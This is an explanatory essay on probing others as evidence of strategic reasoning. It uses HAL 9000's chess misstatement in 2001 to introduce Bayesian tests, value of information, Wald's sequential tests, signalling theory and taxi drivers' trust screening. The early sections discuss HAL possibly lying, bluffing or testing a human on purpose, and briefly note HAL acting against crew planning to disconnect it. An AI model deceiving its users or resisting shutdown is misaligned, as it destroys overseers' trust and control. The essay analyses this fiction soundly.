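# Testing others before acting as evidence of strategic reasoning in machines

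## A chess error that may have been a test, and the terms needed to judge it

A test, or probe, is an act that an agent or its designer chooses in order to learn from another party's response. A lender who advances a small sum to a stranger may be testing, and so may a program that opens a game with a hostile move to see whether the opponent retaliates. Such acts look like evidence of strategic reasoning, which means choosing what to do by working out what others will do from what they want and believe, including what they believe about the agent. The strength of that evidence depends on where the test came from. A machine can test people because it reasons about them or because somebody programmed it to, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

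In Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronaut Frank Poole plays chess as White against HAL 9000, the computer that runs his spaceship. Poole takes a pawn with his queen, HAL takes a pawn next to Poole's king, and Poole moves a rook. HAL then apologises and says that its queen will go to "bishop three", Poole's bishop will capture the queen, and HAL's knight will capture the bishop, giving mate. Poole looks at the board, agrees and resigns.

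HAL has made two mistakes. The players are using descriptive notation, an older English system that counts ranks from the side of whoever is moving. The third rank from Poole's edge of the board is the sixth from HAL's, so HAL should have said "bishop six". The mate is also slower than HAL claims, because Poole does not have to capture HAL's queen. Pau points out in *Franck Poole vs HAL 9000* that Poole could play his own queen instead and hold out for a couple more moves, though he would still lose.

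### What the error might have been

Clay Waldrop thinks that HAL got the number wrong on purpose. A contributor to *HAL 9000 Playing Chess in 2001*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, quotes his argument at length. Waldrop reasons that the film-makers are unlikely to have blundered, because Kubrick was a perfectionist who knew chess and they took the moves from a master game. He also argues that a chess machine could not misreport a position by accident. He suggests that perhaps HAL wanted to find out whether Poole was fit to carry out the mission, and Poole's failure to object marked him as a risk. Waldrop acknowledges that a deliberate error might have exposed HAL, but answers that nobody was recording the moves except possibly HAL.

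This argument by elimination rules out other explanations too quickly. The first is that the film-makers made the mistake. The film's moves come from a master game, Roesch against Willi Schlage, which Waldrop dates to 1913. The chess writer Tim Krabbé (1999), in *Willi Schlage*, calls that year an error, and Pau places the game in Hamburg in 1910, the year Schlage won a tournament section there. The date matters little to the argument. The borrowing also matters less than Waldrop thinks, because the old game supplied only the moves. Somebody still had to turn Black's queen move into a line of English dialogue, and the mistake is in that line.

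It is unclear whether Kubrick would have caught the error. Krabbé considers the game a plain one and suspects that a player impressed by its queen sacrifice might be weak enough to make a mistake in the notation. Jeremy Bernstein, who played Kubrick in London before the filming, describes a stronger player in The New York Review of Books. Kubrick had once played for money in the park, and he beat Bernstein four times before losing the fifth game. The forum user saturnberry, in *2001's Frank Poole vs. HAL 9000's game*, recalls the film's two leading actors saying in a recorded commentary that Kubrick had mentioned an error by HAL in this game, which would mean he knew about it. Even if this third-hand account is accurate, it would be evidence of Kubrick's intention, not HAL's, and would leave open why the character errs.

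The premise that a machine could not make such a mistake is also doubtful. Daniel Dennett (1996), in a draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, identifies HAL's supposed infallibility as the weakest point in the story Arthur C. Clarke wrote with Kubrick. A heuristic program copes with an enormous space of possibilities by cutting its search short, so it can miss things. This could explain the false mate better than the wrong number, since naming a square takes no search. But it does show that a machine's error need not be deliberate.

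Malfunction therefore remains a possible explanation. Pau reports the conjecture that both mistakes are early signs of HAL's breakdown. In Clarke's novel, HAL begins to make mistakes under the strain of concealing the truth from the crew, though that passage is not about chess. Idyllopus Press makes a milder suggestion, that HAL describes the move from Poole's side of the board, which would make the number right and only the point of view wrong. HAL might count ranks this way in every game, but we can't tell from the scene, because "bishop three" is the only rank number HAL speaks in it. The other moves HAL names are all captures.

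Then there are readings on which HAL errs deliberately but is not testing anybody. Bill Wall (2007), in *2001: A Chess Space Odyssey*, says flatly that the computer was cheating, and readers who commented on his article took the false mate for a bluff or for practice at lying. An annotated score that Steve K. posted in *HAL vs Frank Chess Match* likewise raises both an impending breakdown and a deliberate deception. A bluff and a test can consist of exactly the same words. The bluffer wants Poole to resign and has no need to learn anything, while the tester wants to learn something and may not care whether Poole resigns. Clarke's novel adds one more possibility, since there HAL's makers have set it to win only half its games, for the sake of morale. Throwing a game under that setting means playing badly on purpose without any interest in how the human responds. (The setting cannot explain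 the film, where HAL's errors do nothing to help Poole.)

The chess error therefore fits at least five explanations, and the film's later events do not show which is right. Waldrop connects Poole's silence with HAL's decision that the crew endangers the mission. But HAL later learns that Poole and his crewmate Dave Bowman are planning to disconnect it, which is reason enough for what it does next, regardless of the chess game.

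### Two kinds of intentional system

For Waldrop to be right, HAL must at least be the sort of system that could set a trap for a person. To describe such systems, Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, easily qualifies. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn, which the human experts watching would not have dared to do. The natural explanation is that Deep Blue wanted the pawn and had worked out that there was time to take it.

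A higher-order intentional system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Dennett finds little sign of this in Deep Blue. Its search does avoid going down the same branch twice, which is self-monitoring of a kind, but the designers built that policy in and Deep Blue has no flexible control over it. Nor can Deep Blue discuss its play or criticise the parameters that govern it. HAL "purports" to belong to the higher order, in Dennett's careful verb, and the evidence is a handful of lines. When HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like this before, it is noticing that something is new as well as reacting to it. It reports suspicions that it cannot put out of its mind. And it professes enthusiasm for the mission in words that might be sincere or might be a ploy. Dennett's view is that anything capable of meaning such a sentence must also be capable of not meaning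 it, so that duplicity arrives along with the extra layer of mind. (He allows that the emotional lines could be stock phrases, one thing that "programmed that way" might mean.)

Most of these examples concern HAL's view of its own states. To test Poole, HAL would need beliefs about what Poole notices and thinks. Playing chess is poor evidence of such beliefs. Deep Blue chose its moves by minimax search, which assumes that the opponent will find the strongest reply. A player who prepares for that reply needs no beliefs about the particular opponent, and both players can see the whole position, so Deep Blue had no reason to test Kasparov. HAL's announcement is a little different, because the quick mate works only if Poole takes the queen, which is not his longest defence. HAL may have miscalculated, predicted what Poole in particular would do, or counted on him not to check the analysis.

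### What a test could tell the tester

Suppose that HAL was testing Poole. What would the silence have taught it? Game theorists call the hidden characteristic that fixes how a player will act the player's type. In Waldrop's story the types are fit and unfit; in most of the problems that lead people to test one another they are trustworthy and untrustworthy. Before the test HAL gives some probability to Poole's being fit, which is the prior. After hearing the response it should hold a revised probability, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

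P(fit | silent) = P(silent | fit) × P(fit) / P(silent)

The last term is the overall chance of silence, which is the chance that Poole is fit and silent plus the chance that he is unfit and silent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that Poole is fit is 0.8, and that an unfit astronaut would stay silent 95 times in 100. If a fit astronaut would stay silent only 10 times in 100, Poole's silence is strong evidence that he is unfit. The posterior probability that he is fit falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.19), or about 0.30. Waldrop's conclusion depends on figures roughly like these.

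Another contributor to the Straight Dope thread gives a reason to doubt them. Poole may have heard "bishop three", but he would have seen the actual move, and an astronaut who goes by the real situation when an instrument misreports it is showing good judgement. On that view, a fit astronaut might easily stay silent 80 times in 100. The posterior is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.19), or about 0.77, and HAL has learned almost nothing. A response is informative only to the extent that the two types would give it at different rates, so a tester who ignores that difference will read far too much into the response.

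Poole does not know that anyone is testing him, so he has no reason to change his behaviour to influence the tester. Signalling and screening are different. In signalling, the tested party can act to show or fake a type. In screening, the tester designs a choice that each type will make differently.

### Two games and the idea of equilibrium

A test is worth having when something hangs on the other party's type, and two standard games describe what that something usually is.

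In a trust game, one player decides whether to make itself vulnerable to another, for instance by handing over money, a secret or control of a ship. The second player then honours the trust or exploits it. Suppose both players do better when trust is honoured than when they have no dealings, but the second does better still by exploiting it. In a one-off encounter, the second player would exploit any trust, so the first expects this and offers none, and both lose the gain they could have had. If some second players are of a type that honours trust, however, the first player's decision depends on how probable that type is, and a test that shifts the probability can change the decision.

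In a prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, so both are at risk at the same time. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects instead of cooperating scores 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

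Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own play. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round, since either player could switch to defection and collect 5. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be a good outcome or one the players reached by reasoning. A population of simple programs can settle into an equilibrium without any of them representing the others.

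### Four grades of tester

That last possibility calls for a finer scale than Dennett's. He classifies systems by how an observer can explain their behaviour, so even a very simple device may qualify as an intentional system. Judging a test requires knowing what the tester itself uses to choose the test and interpret the answer. The four grades below were devised for this reference and are not an established classification. The right-hand column assumes that HAL's error really was a test.

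| Grade | What the tester uses | HAL's error at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A set probe and a set response to each answer, with no model of the other party | HAL's makers schedule one false statement per game, and HAL logs whether the player objects |
| Behaviour model | A statistical prediction of what the other party will do, with no goals or beliefs in it | HAL has counted how often Poole corrects errors and picks one that he might or might not catch |
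| Model of goals and beliefs | A prediction that the tester derives from what the other party wants and thinks true | HAL considers that Poole wants a pleasant game and believes what he sees on the screen |
| Nested model | A model of the other party that includes that party's model of the tester | HAL considers that Poole thinks HAL cannot err, and that catching an error would change his mind |

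The fixed-rule version is more plausible than it may seem. One contributor to the Straight Dope thread recalls HAL admitting that it is working on routine psychological evaluations of the crew. A planted mistake could be an item in such an evaluation, written years earlier by a psychologist on Earth. All the strategic reasoning behind the test would then have been the psychologist's.

A tester with a behaviour model can adapt. It can drop a probe that Poole always answers in the same way, and it can improve with more data. But the model doesn't explain why Poole stays silent, so the tester has trouble when his reasons change and his past record no longer applies. A tester with a model of his goals and beliefs can do better there. It could work out that the probe is a bad one, because a man watching the correct move on a screen has little reason to quibble over a spoken number. If HAL did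 reason about Poole's beliefs, it should probably have chosen a different test.

Waldrop's account does not assume the same grade throughout. A fixed rule is enough to plant an error and note the response. The remark about the unrecorded moves assumes a nested model, because a HAL that worries about getting caught has a view of what people would think of it if they knew. Nothing shown on screen supports the stronger assumption over the weaker one.

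An apparent test raises two questions. The first is whether it was a test at all, meaning that the agent or its designer chose the act for what the response would reveal. If it was, the second is which grade of tester it supports. Bayes' rule applies to the second question just as it applied to Poole, with the grades in place of the types. An observed test favours a nested model over a fixed rule only to the extent that a nested model made that test more probable. All four versions of HAL could have said "bishop three", so hearing it should barely change a viewer's beliefs about which version is correct. HAL's next act would be better evidence if Poole had learned beforehand that HAL sometimes plants errors to see who is paying attention. A HAL on a fixed schedule would plant the next error regardless, while a HAL that kept track of what Poole knew about it would have a reason to try something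 else.

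## When a test is worth its cost

A test that the other party does not suspect, like the one HAL may have set Poole, is the easiest to analyse, because the tester can treat the other party as something that simply responds. The tester only has to work out whether the response is worth the effort of getting it.

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities face this problem all day. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill interviewed drivers in Belfast and New York, where robbers or terrorists sometimes pose as passengers. A New York driver may meet more than twenty strangers in a shift and must decide quickly, with little information, whether to accept each one. Refusing everyone would be safe but would earn the driver nothing.

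### The driver's threshold

Gambetta and Hamill describe the encounter as a trust game with two types of passenger. A bad passenger gets 4 from exploiting the driver and 1 from behaving, while a good passenger gets −4 from exploiting the driver and 2 from behaving. Bad passengers therefore exploit the driver and good passengers behave. The driver's payoffs are as follows.

| | Good passenger | Bad passenger |
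|---|---|---|
| **Pick up** | 3 | −3 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrative. A driver who knew the passenger's type would have nothing to decide, so the whole difficulty lies in not knowing it. If p is the probability that the passenger is good, picking up is worth on average

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

This is more than the 0 from refusing only when p is above one half.

The threshold is one half because the possible gain and loss are equal. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the driver should accept when p is above L / (G + L). Real losses can be far larger than a fare. Gambetta and Hamill cite a 1996 federal estimate that an American taxi driver was sixty times as likely as the average worker to be murdered on the job. If the loss were 300 rather than 3, the threshold would be 0.99, and a driver could be right to refuse a stranger who was very probably honest.

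### One question before the door opens

Suppose the payoffs are 3 and −3 again, and the driver thinks a particular stranger has a 0.4 chance of being good. Picking the stranger up then has an expected payoff of 6 × 0.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the driver should refuse and get 0.

Now suppose that the driver can first ask a question, perhaps about the place the stranger has just left, and that 90% of good passengers and 30% of bad ones answer it satisfactorily. A good passenger who passes turns up with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a bad passenger who passes turns up with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The overall chance of a pass is 0.54, and Bayes' rule gives

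P(good | pass) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

That is above the threshold, so the driver should accept, for an average payoff of 6 × 0.67 − 3 = 1. After a failure, the probability of a good passenger drops to 0.04 / 0.46, or about 0.09, and the driver should refuse. The driver has a 0.54 chance of accepting, with an average payoff of 1, and otherwise gets 0, so the overall average is 0.54. Without the question the average was 0, so the question is worth 0.54 before subtracting its cost.

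Asking might take a few seconds in traffic or risk offending an honest customer. If this drawback amounts to 0.2 on the same scale, asking still leaves the driver 0.34 better off. If it amounts to 0.6, the driver should refuse without asking. A question that perfectly separated good strangers from bad would be worth 1.2, since the driver would collect 3 from the 40% who are good and lose nothing to the rest. The actual question is worth less mostly because some bad passengers pass.

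The table below shows how the value changes with the share of bad passengers who pass, while good passengers still pass 90% of the time.

| Bad passengers who pass | Belief after a pass | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0 |

At 60% a pass only brings the driver up to the threshold, where accepting and refusing are equally good. At 80% a pass still raises the driver's belief, from 0.40 to 0.43, but the driver refuses either way. The answer carries information and yet has no value, because it can't change what the driver does. (Above about 93% the question becomes slightly useful again, for an odd reason: so few bad passengers fail that a failure becomes a sign of honesty.)

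The value of the question also depends on the driver's prior belief. With pass rates of 90% and 30%, the question has value only when that prior is between 0.25 and 0.875. Below that range the driver would refuse even after a pass, and above it the driver would accept even after a failure. The question is most valuable at a prior of 0.5, where the driver is least sure whether to accept.

Higher stakes shift this range, so even a driver who trusts nearly everyone may have good reason to test passengers. If a bad passenger means a loss of 300 for the driver and the prior is 0.98, accepting blindly is worth −3.06 on average, while accepting only those who pass the same question is worth about 0.85.

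### The value of information

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the general theory in 1966. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker sees a test's result first. Write a for an act, t for a type, r for a response and U(a, t) for the payoff from taking act a with type t. Then

value = Σ_r P(r) × max_a [Σ_t P(t | r) × U(a, t)] − max_a [Σ_t P(t) × U(a, t)]

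Someone who hears the response to a test can choose the best act for that response, while someone who doesn't must choose the best act on the prior alone. A test is worth running when the first person's average payoff exceeds the second's by more than the test costs. In the taxi example these payoffs are 0.54 and 0, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.54.

The difference is never negative, since a tester who hears an unhelpful answer can ignore it and act as before. This assumes that the tester has the right probabilities and that asking does not change the types or the payoffs. A question that made an honest passenger angry enough to attack the driver would break the second assumption.

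### When to stop asking

The driver can ask more than one question. After one pass, the probability of a good passenger is 0.67, and a second question, equally good and independent of the first, would be worth another 0.50. After two passes, the probability is 0.86 and a third question would add only 0.04, so at some point the driver should stop asking and decide.

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a theory of when to stop a test during the Second World War. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy, who wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending an experiment early. The review says he was trying to estimate the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit an approaching dive bomber. The economist Milton Friedman, who worked in the same research group as Wald, instead remembered a comparison of two projectiles.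 In his account, the standard method required a set number of firings, perhaps a thousand, and Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer long before the end.

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) defines a sequential test as one with three options after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation. The investigator decides beforehand which risks of error are tolerable. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two actions.

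Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score of how many times more probable the responses so far would be from one type than from the other. In the taxi example, the score starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. If the driver is willing to refuse 5% of good passengers and accept 5% of bad ones, Wald's approximate limits are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for accepting and 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 for refusing. Three straight passes bring the score to 27, so the driver accepts. Two straight failures bring it to 1/49, so the driver refuses. One pass and one failure bring it to 3/7, which is between the limits, so the driver asks again.

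About 73% of good passengers would satisfy the driver in three questions, and the driver would reject 49% of bad ones after two. Either type would take about four questions on average. A fixed-length quiz would need seven questions to keep both error rates below 5%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, among all tests with error rates at least as low, Wald's takes the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. A single run may still take longer than average. Wojton and colleagues note that an American military handbook on reliability therefore advises planners to budget for the longest test they will allow rather than the expected one.

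Stopping early is safe only if the decision rule accounts for it. Wojton and colleagues warn that repeated looks at the data can produce wrong results if the analyst doesn't adjust for them. A driver who asked up to three questions and accepted at the first good answer would let in 66% of bad passengers, because each would get three chances. At the original prior of 0.4, this procedure would be worth less than 0.02, far less than asking one question and acting on the answer.

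Wald's two limits control the error rates, but a driver may care more directly about payoffs and the cost of each question. Let V(p) be the best average payoff that the driver can get from belief p onwards, p′ the belief after the next answer and c the cost of asking. Then

V(p) = max{0, 6p − 3, E[V(p′)] − c}

The three entries stand for refusing, accepting and asking again. The driver should refuse below the lower cutoff, accept above the higher one and ask again in between. The range in which the driver should ask is narrower when questions cost more.

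V appears on both sides of the equation because one answer can make the next question worth asking. After a pass and a failure, for instance, the belief is 0.22. One more question is worth nothing by itself, since even a pass would leave the belief below one half. But two passes would raise it to 0.72, and the chance of getting them is worth 0.33 before costs, so a driver who looked only one question ahead would stop asking too soon.

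### The same sums for a valve

These calculations don't depend on the passenger having a mind. Suppose an engineer has a crate of valves, 40% of them sound. Installing a sound valve gains 3, installing a faulty one loses 3, and a pressure test passes 90% of sound valves and 30% of faulty ones. The test is worth 0.54. This test, too, becomes worthless once 60% of faulty valves pass, and the engineer can use the same rule to decide when to stop testing.

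Sequential testing has mostly been used on problems like this. In 1929, H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig published one forerunner, a scheme for inspecting batches of manufactured goods in which a small sample settles the clear cases and only borderline batches need a larger one. Wojton and colleagues describe later uses in clinical trials and in checking how long military equipment runs between failures. A drug trial involves people, but the investigators can decide when to stop it without a theory of what the patients believe.

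Even a shrewd choice between tests may need no such theory. Suppose 60% of good passengers can answer a second question, but only 5% of bad ones can. At a prior of 0.4, this question is worth 0.63, against 0.54 for the easier first one, even though it turns away four in ten good passengers. To choose the harder question, a machine needs only two pairs of pass rates and some multiplication, though an observer might suspect that it understood how robbers think. The choice therefore puts the machine no higher than the behaviour model among the four grades of tester.

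### Where the pass rates come from

The problem with this argument is that it assumes the pass rates are known. For valves, the engineer can learn them by testing valves already known to be sound or faulty, and by cutting open the rejects to see whether the test was right.

A taxi driver has a harder time keeping such records. Drivers who refuse everyone who fails a question never find out how many of those people were honest. Gambetta and Hamill point out that mistaken distrust can last because drivers avoid the encounters that would correct it. Mistaken trust is easier to discover, though the driver may come to harm in finding out.

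The errors matter because the estimated value of information depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the driver believes 30% of bad passengers pass when the true figure is 80%, perhaps because robbers have learned the answer. The driver expects to gain 0.54 from asking and accepting those who pass, but this policy actually loses 0.36 on average, which is worse than refusing everybody.

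With an unfamiliar person, there may be no relevant record. The driver then has to work out the pass rates from what different people would want and know. Someone who has spent the evening in a pub will probably know its name without trying. A robber who has picked a dark corner near the pub wants an easy victim and may not have learned its name. Gambetta and Hamill describe Belfast drivers probing for knowledge that only a genuine customer is likely to have. Choosing such a question without earlier answers to count seems to require a model of other people's goals and beliefs.

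But the driver's model of passengers can be quite crude. In the worked example, passing the test justifies accepting a passenger whenever fewer than 60% of bad passengers can pass, so drivers who guess 20% and 50% will act alike once they have asked. Drivers also don't need to reason afresh about every stranger. They may be able to use rates from thousands of earlier passengers for a new one who resembles them, and an older driver may teach others a good question without explaining why it works.

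A machine could get its rates in any of these ways, or its designer could type them in. Two machines might then ask the same well-chosen question, one because it worked out what a robber wouldn't know and the other because it read 30% from a table. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know where the 30% came from, or see what each machine asked someone the table didn't cover.

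## Testing someone who knows what a pass is worth

A robber who passes a taxi driver's test gains a victim, so he has a reason to find out what the driver looks for and to supply it. An engineer can treat the share of faulty valves that pass a pressure test as a fixed number, because valves can't prepare for the test. But the share of robbers who pass depends on how many of them choose to prepare, which in turn depends on how the driver treats people who pass.

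### Signalling and screening

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studies the case in which the informed side moves first. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, but an employer can't see which kind an applicant is. Education doesn't increase what workers produce, but the less productive ones find it harder, so y units of education cost them y and cost the more productive workers y/2.

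Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 available without it. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and does better to skip it. The employers find that every educated worker does produce 2, so they have no reason to change their rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work.

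The productive workers pay for this information. If half of all workers were productive and nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signaling, a productive worker keeps only 1.25 after paying for the education. A test can therefore correctly identify people as good and still leave them worse off than if it did not exist.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, let the uninformed side move first. An insurer can't see which customers are accident-prone, but it can offer a choice between full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. People who expect accidents want full cover. Careful people can live with partial cover, so customers reveal their type by choosing. The partial policy has to be thin enough to put off the accident-prone, which means that careful people go without cover they would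 gladly buy at a fair price. A single policy for everybody would not survive competition, because a rival could offer slightly less cover for slightly less money and draw the careful customers away. (When accident-prone customers are rare, even the pair of policies is open to attack by a rival, and the market may have no equilibrium at all.)

A passenger who waits under a streetlamp to reassure drivers is signalling, while a driver who winds down the window to question them is screening.

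### What happens when mimics can pay

A mimic is an untrustworthy person who deliberately shows the signs of a trustworthy one. The number of mimics depends on how much they lose by showing the sign. In the taxi game, a bad passenger gains 4 by getting in and robbing the driver, a good passenger gains 2 from the ride, and either gets nothing if the driver refuses. Suppose passengers can show a sign of honesty, and a good passenger loses 0.2 by showing it.

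If showing the sign lowers a bad passenger's payoff by 5, only good passengers show it. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and the driver can tell them apart.

If showing the sign lowers a bad passenger's payoff by only 1, and the driver starts out 80% sure that a stranger is good, everyone shows the sign and the driver accepts everyone who does. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which good and bad passengers act alike. The driver is still only 80% sure after seeing the sign. Passengers keep showing it anyway, because a driver who expects the sign will turn away anyone without it.

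Now suppose that the driver is only 40% sure, and the sign still costs a bad passenger 1. If every bad passenger showed it, the driver would refuse them all and nobody would pay for the sign. If no bad passenger showed it, the driver would accept everyone who did, and every bad passenger would want it. The stable pattern lies between these. Two-thirds of bad passengers show the sign, which makes them 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of all strangers, the same share as the good ones. A stranger with the sign is then exactly as likely to be bad as good, and the driver is indifferent. If the driver accepts a quarter of them, a bad passenger's average gain is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which just covers the cost. Game theorists call this pattern partly separating. (Nobody has to toss a coin. Two-thirds can be the share of robbers who take the trouble, and a quarter the share of drivers who stop.)

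The table shows what happens at a 40% prior as the sign becomes more expensive to fake.

| Cost to a bad passenger | Bad passengers who show the sign | Chance of a lift with the sign | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 1.2 |

Raising the cost from 1 to 3 does not reduce the number of mimics. It helps honest passengers, who get a lift three times as often, but the driver still earns nothing on average. In the earlier example, the share of bad passengers who could pass the driver's question was given, and the question became worthless once that share reached 60%. Here, more robbers fake the sign until it is worthless to the driver, unless faking it costs more than the 4 they stand to gain.

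A robber can give a spoken assurance as easily as an honest passenger can. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. In their main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on exactly that number, and the speaker wants an action that is a little higher. If the difference is 0.1, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then acts on 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. A speaker who knows that the number is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions, and so gains nothing by lying. If the report were more detailed, the speaker would gain by exaggerating, and the listener would stop believing it. Once the difference reaches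 0.25, the speaker's statements convey nothing. The interests of a driver and a robber differ by more than that, and robbers and honest passengers alike want the driver to think them honest, so hearing "I'm no trouble" doesn't change the driver's belief.

### The "can" and "cannot" conditions

In *Trust in Signs*, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta (2001) applied these ideas to trust. On their account, a sign is fully reliable when the genuine person gains more from being believed than the sign costs him, and the mimic gains less from being believed than the sign costs the mimic. Gambetta and Hamill call these the "can" and "cannot" conditions. With the taxi figures, a reliable sign must cost a good passenger less than 2 and a bad one more than 4.

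The first condition is usually easy to meet, because talking takes an honest person almost no effort. The second is harder. Drinking from the cup is good evidence that the wine is safe, because a poisoner would have to swallow the poison. Some signs take no effort for a genuine person but a great deal for a mimic. A middle-aged woman shows her age and sex without trying, while a young man would need an elaborate disguise. A face that the driver already knows is even better evidence, because nobody else can reproduce it.

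The second condition compares how hard a sign is to fake with what the mimic gains by faking it, so a sign that stops one kind of mimic may not stop another. Learning the name of the nearest pub may be too much trouble for somebody who wants to dodge a fare but not for somebody planning a murder.

Bacharach and Gambetta separate two questions that a person deciding whether to trust someone has to answer: whether the other party is trustworthy, and whether an apparent sign of trustworthiness is genuine. The sociologist James Coleman retold a banking story that raises both. A Norwegian shipowner telephones the London bank Hambros and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, to get a ship released from repairs in Amsterdam. The manager arranges it while the man is still on the line. A trainee then asks how the manager knew that the caller was really the shipowner and that the shipowner would repay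 the money. Even if the manager is quite sure that the shipowner would repay, he could still lose the money to a convincing impostor.

A long record of honest dealing doesn't solve the second problem, because the bank still has to use a voice or a signature to recognise the person the record belongs to.

### How drivers screen and then probe

Gambetta and Hamill applied this theory to the taxi trade in 2001, interviewing 45 drivers in Belfast and later 63 in New York. The sociologists expected to find a logic beneath decisions that drivers often credit to gut feeling or a sixth sense. They expected drivers to ignore signs that anyone could put on, such as a smile or a cross on a necklace, and to look for signs that a villain would find hard to fake. Drivers would first screen passengers by what they could easily see or hear, and would probe only if still in doubt.

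In Belfast the worst danger was sectarian attack, and a driver usually couldn't tell by sight whether a young man was Catholic or Protestant. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Taxi Drivers Brave a Menacing Gauntlet in Belfast’s Bomb-Scarred Ghettos of Fear* that a name or a telephone number could be enough to establish somebody's religion. One driver told Gambetta and Hamill that he knew a passenger's religion as soon as the passenger named the club he wanted to go to. Dispatchers screened callers by address, and new dispatchers asked the drivers which addresses were safe. One dispatcher who moved to a depot on an estate she didn't know could no longer tell whether a caller was a bomber, so she took down the calls and asked the drivers about each one.

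If these signs leave doubt, drivers test the passenger with questions about local streets, pubs and clubs, before the passenger gets in or during the ride.

Robbery was the main threat to drivers in New York, and the livery cab drivers the study focused on faced greater risks than yellow cab drivers. Experienced drivers stop at well-lit corners and avoid dark alleys. Honest passengers and robbers both learn to stand at those corners, so standing there becomes a weaker sign of honesty. An honest passenger whose appearance counts against him has a harder problem. Lawrence Otis Graham, a black writer, described waving a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to make taxis stop. A robber could buy the newspaper for the same price, so it fails the "cannot" condition. Waving it can still help, because if the driver pulls over, the passenger has a chance to give better evidence through the window.

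The method fails when a sign is easier to fake than drivers suppose. The Irish Times' *Belfast's taxi-drivers have no place to hide when the killers strike* describes the murder of John McColgan, who picked up two men from a pub in Andersonstown, in Catholic west Belfast. The men were only posing as passengers, and they shot him and drove off in his car. A colleague said that McColgan could have taken no precautions, because nobody would suspect men who had been out for a drink in a Catholic bar in that part of the city. But the killers only had to be at the pub to pass as such men, and they were evidently willing to go there.

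These interviews are good evidence of what drivers pay attention to, but weaker evidence that they reason as the theory says. Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge that they could not control the relevant variables. They spoke to three robbers in Belfast but could not trace anyone arrested for attacking a driver, so much of what they report about mimics comes from drivers and newspapers. Some of the drivers' lore was also plainly wrong, such as the common belief in Northern Ireland that Catholics have eyes set closer together.

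### Crimes as entrance tests

Criminals have a harder version of the drivers' problem, because the mimic they fear most is a trained police officer. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article published by the RCMP, Canada's federal police, the criminologist Paolo Campana recalls that the FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno crime family as "Donnie Brasco". Pistone could easily have promised loyalty, but an order to commit a serious crime is harder for an undercover officer to obey, because police rules generally forbid undercover officers to use violence except in self-defence. Near the end of the operation, the family ordered Pistone to kill a man. He could not do it, and the FBI soon withdrew him.

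Asking a recruit to commit a crime can expose an undercover officer because, although the act is illegal for everybody, an officer has more to lose. A recruit who is already a criminal adds one more crime to his record, while an officer would lose the prosecution, his career and perhaps his freedom. But the test can fail, because police forces can authorise minor offences, and an informer who is himself a criminal may commit the crime without telling his handlers.

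The crime also gives the gang a hold over the recruit, because its members can report him. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will talk. Suppose the victim confesses to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commits such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely let him go, because the victim now risks exposure if he talks, even though his character is unchanged.

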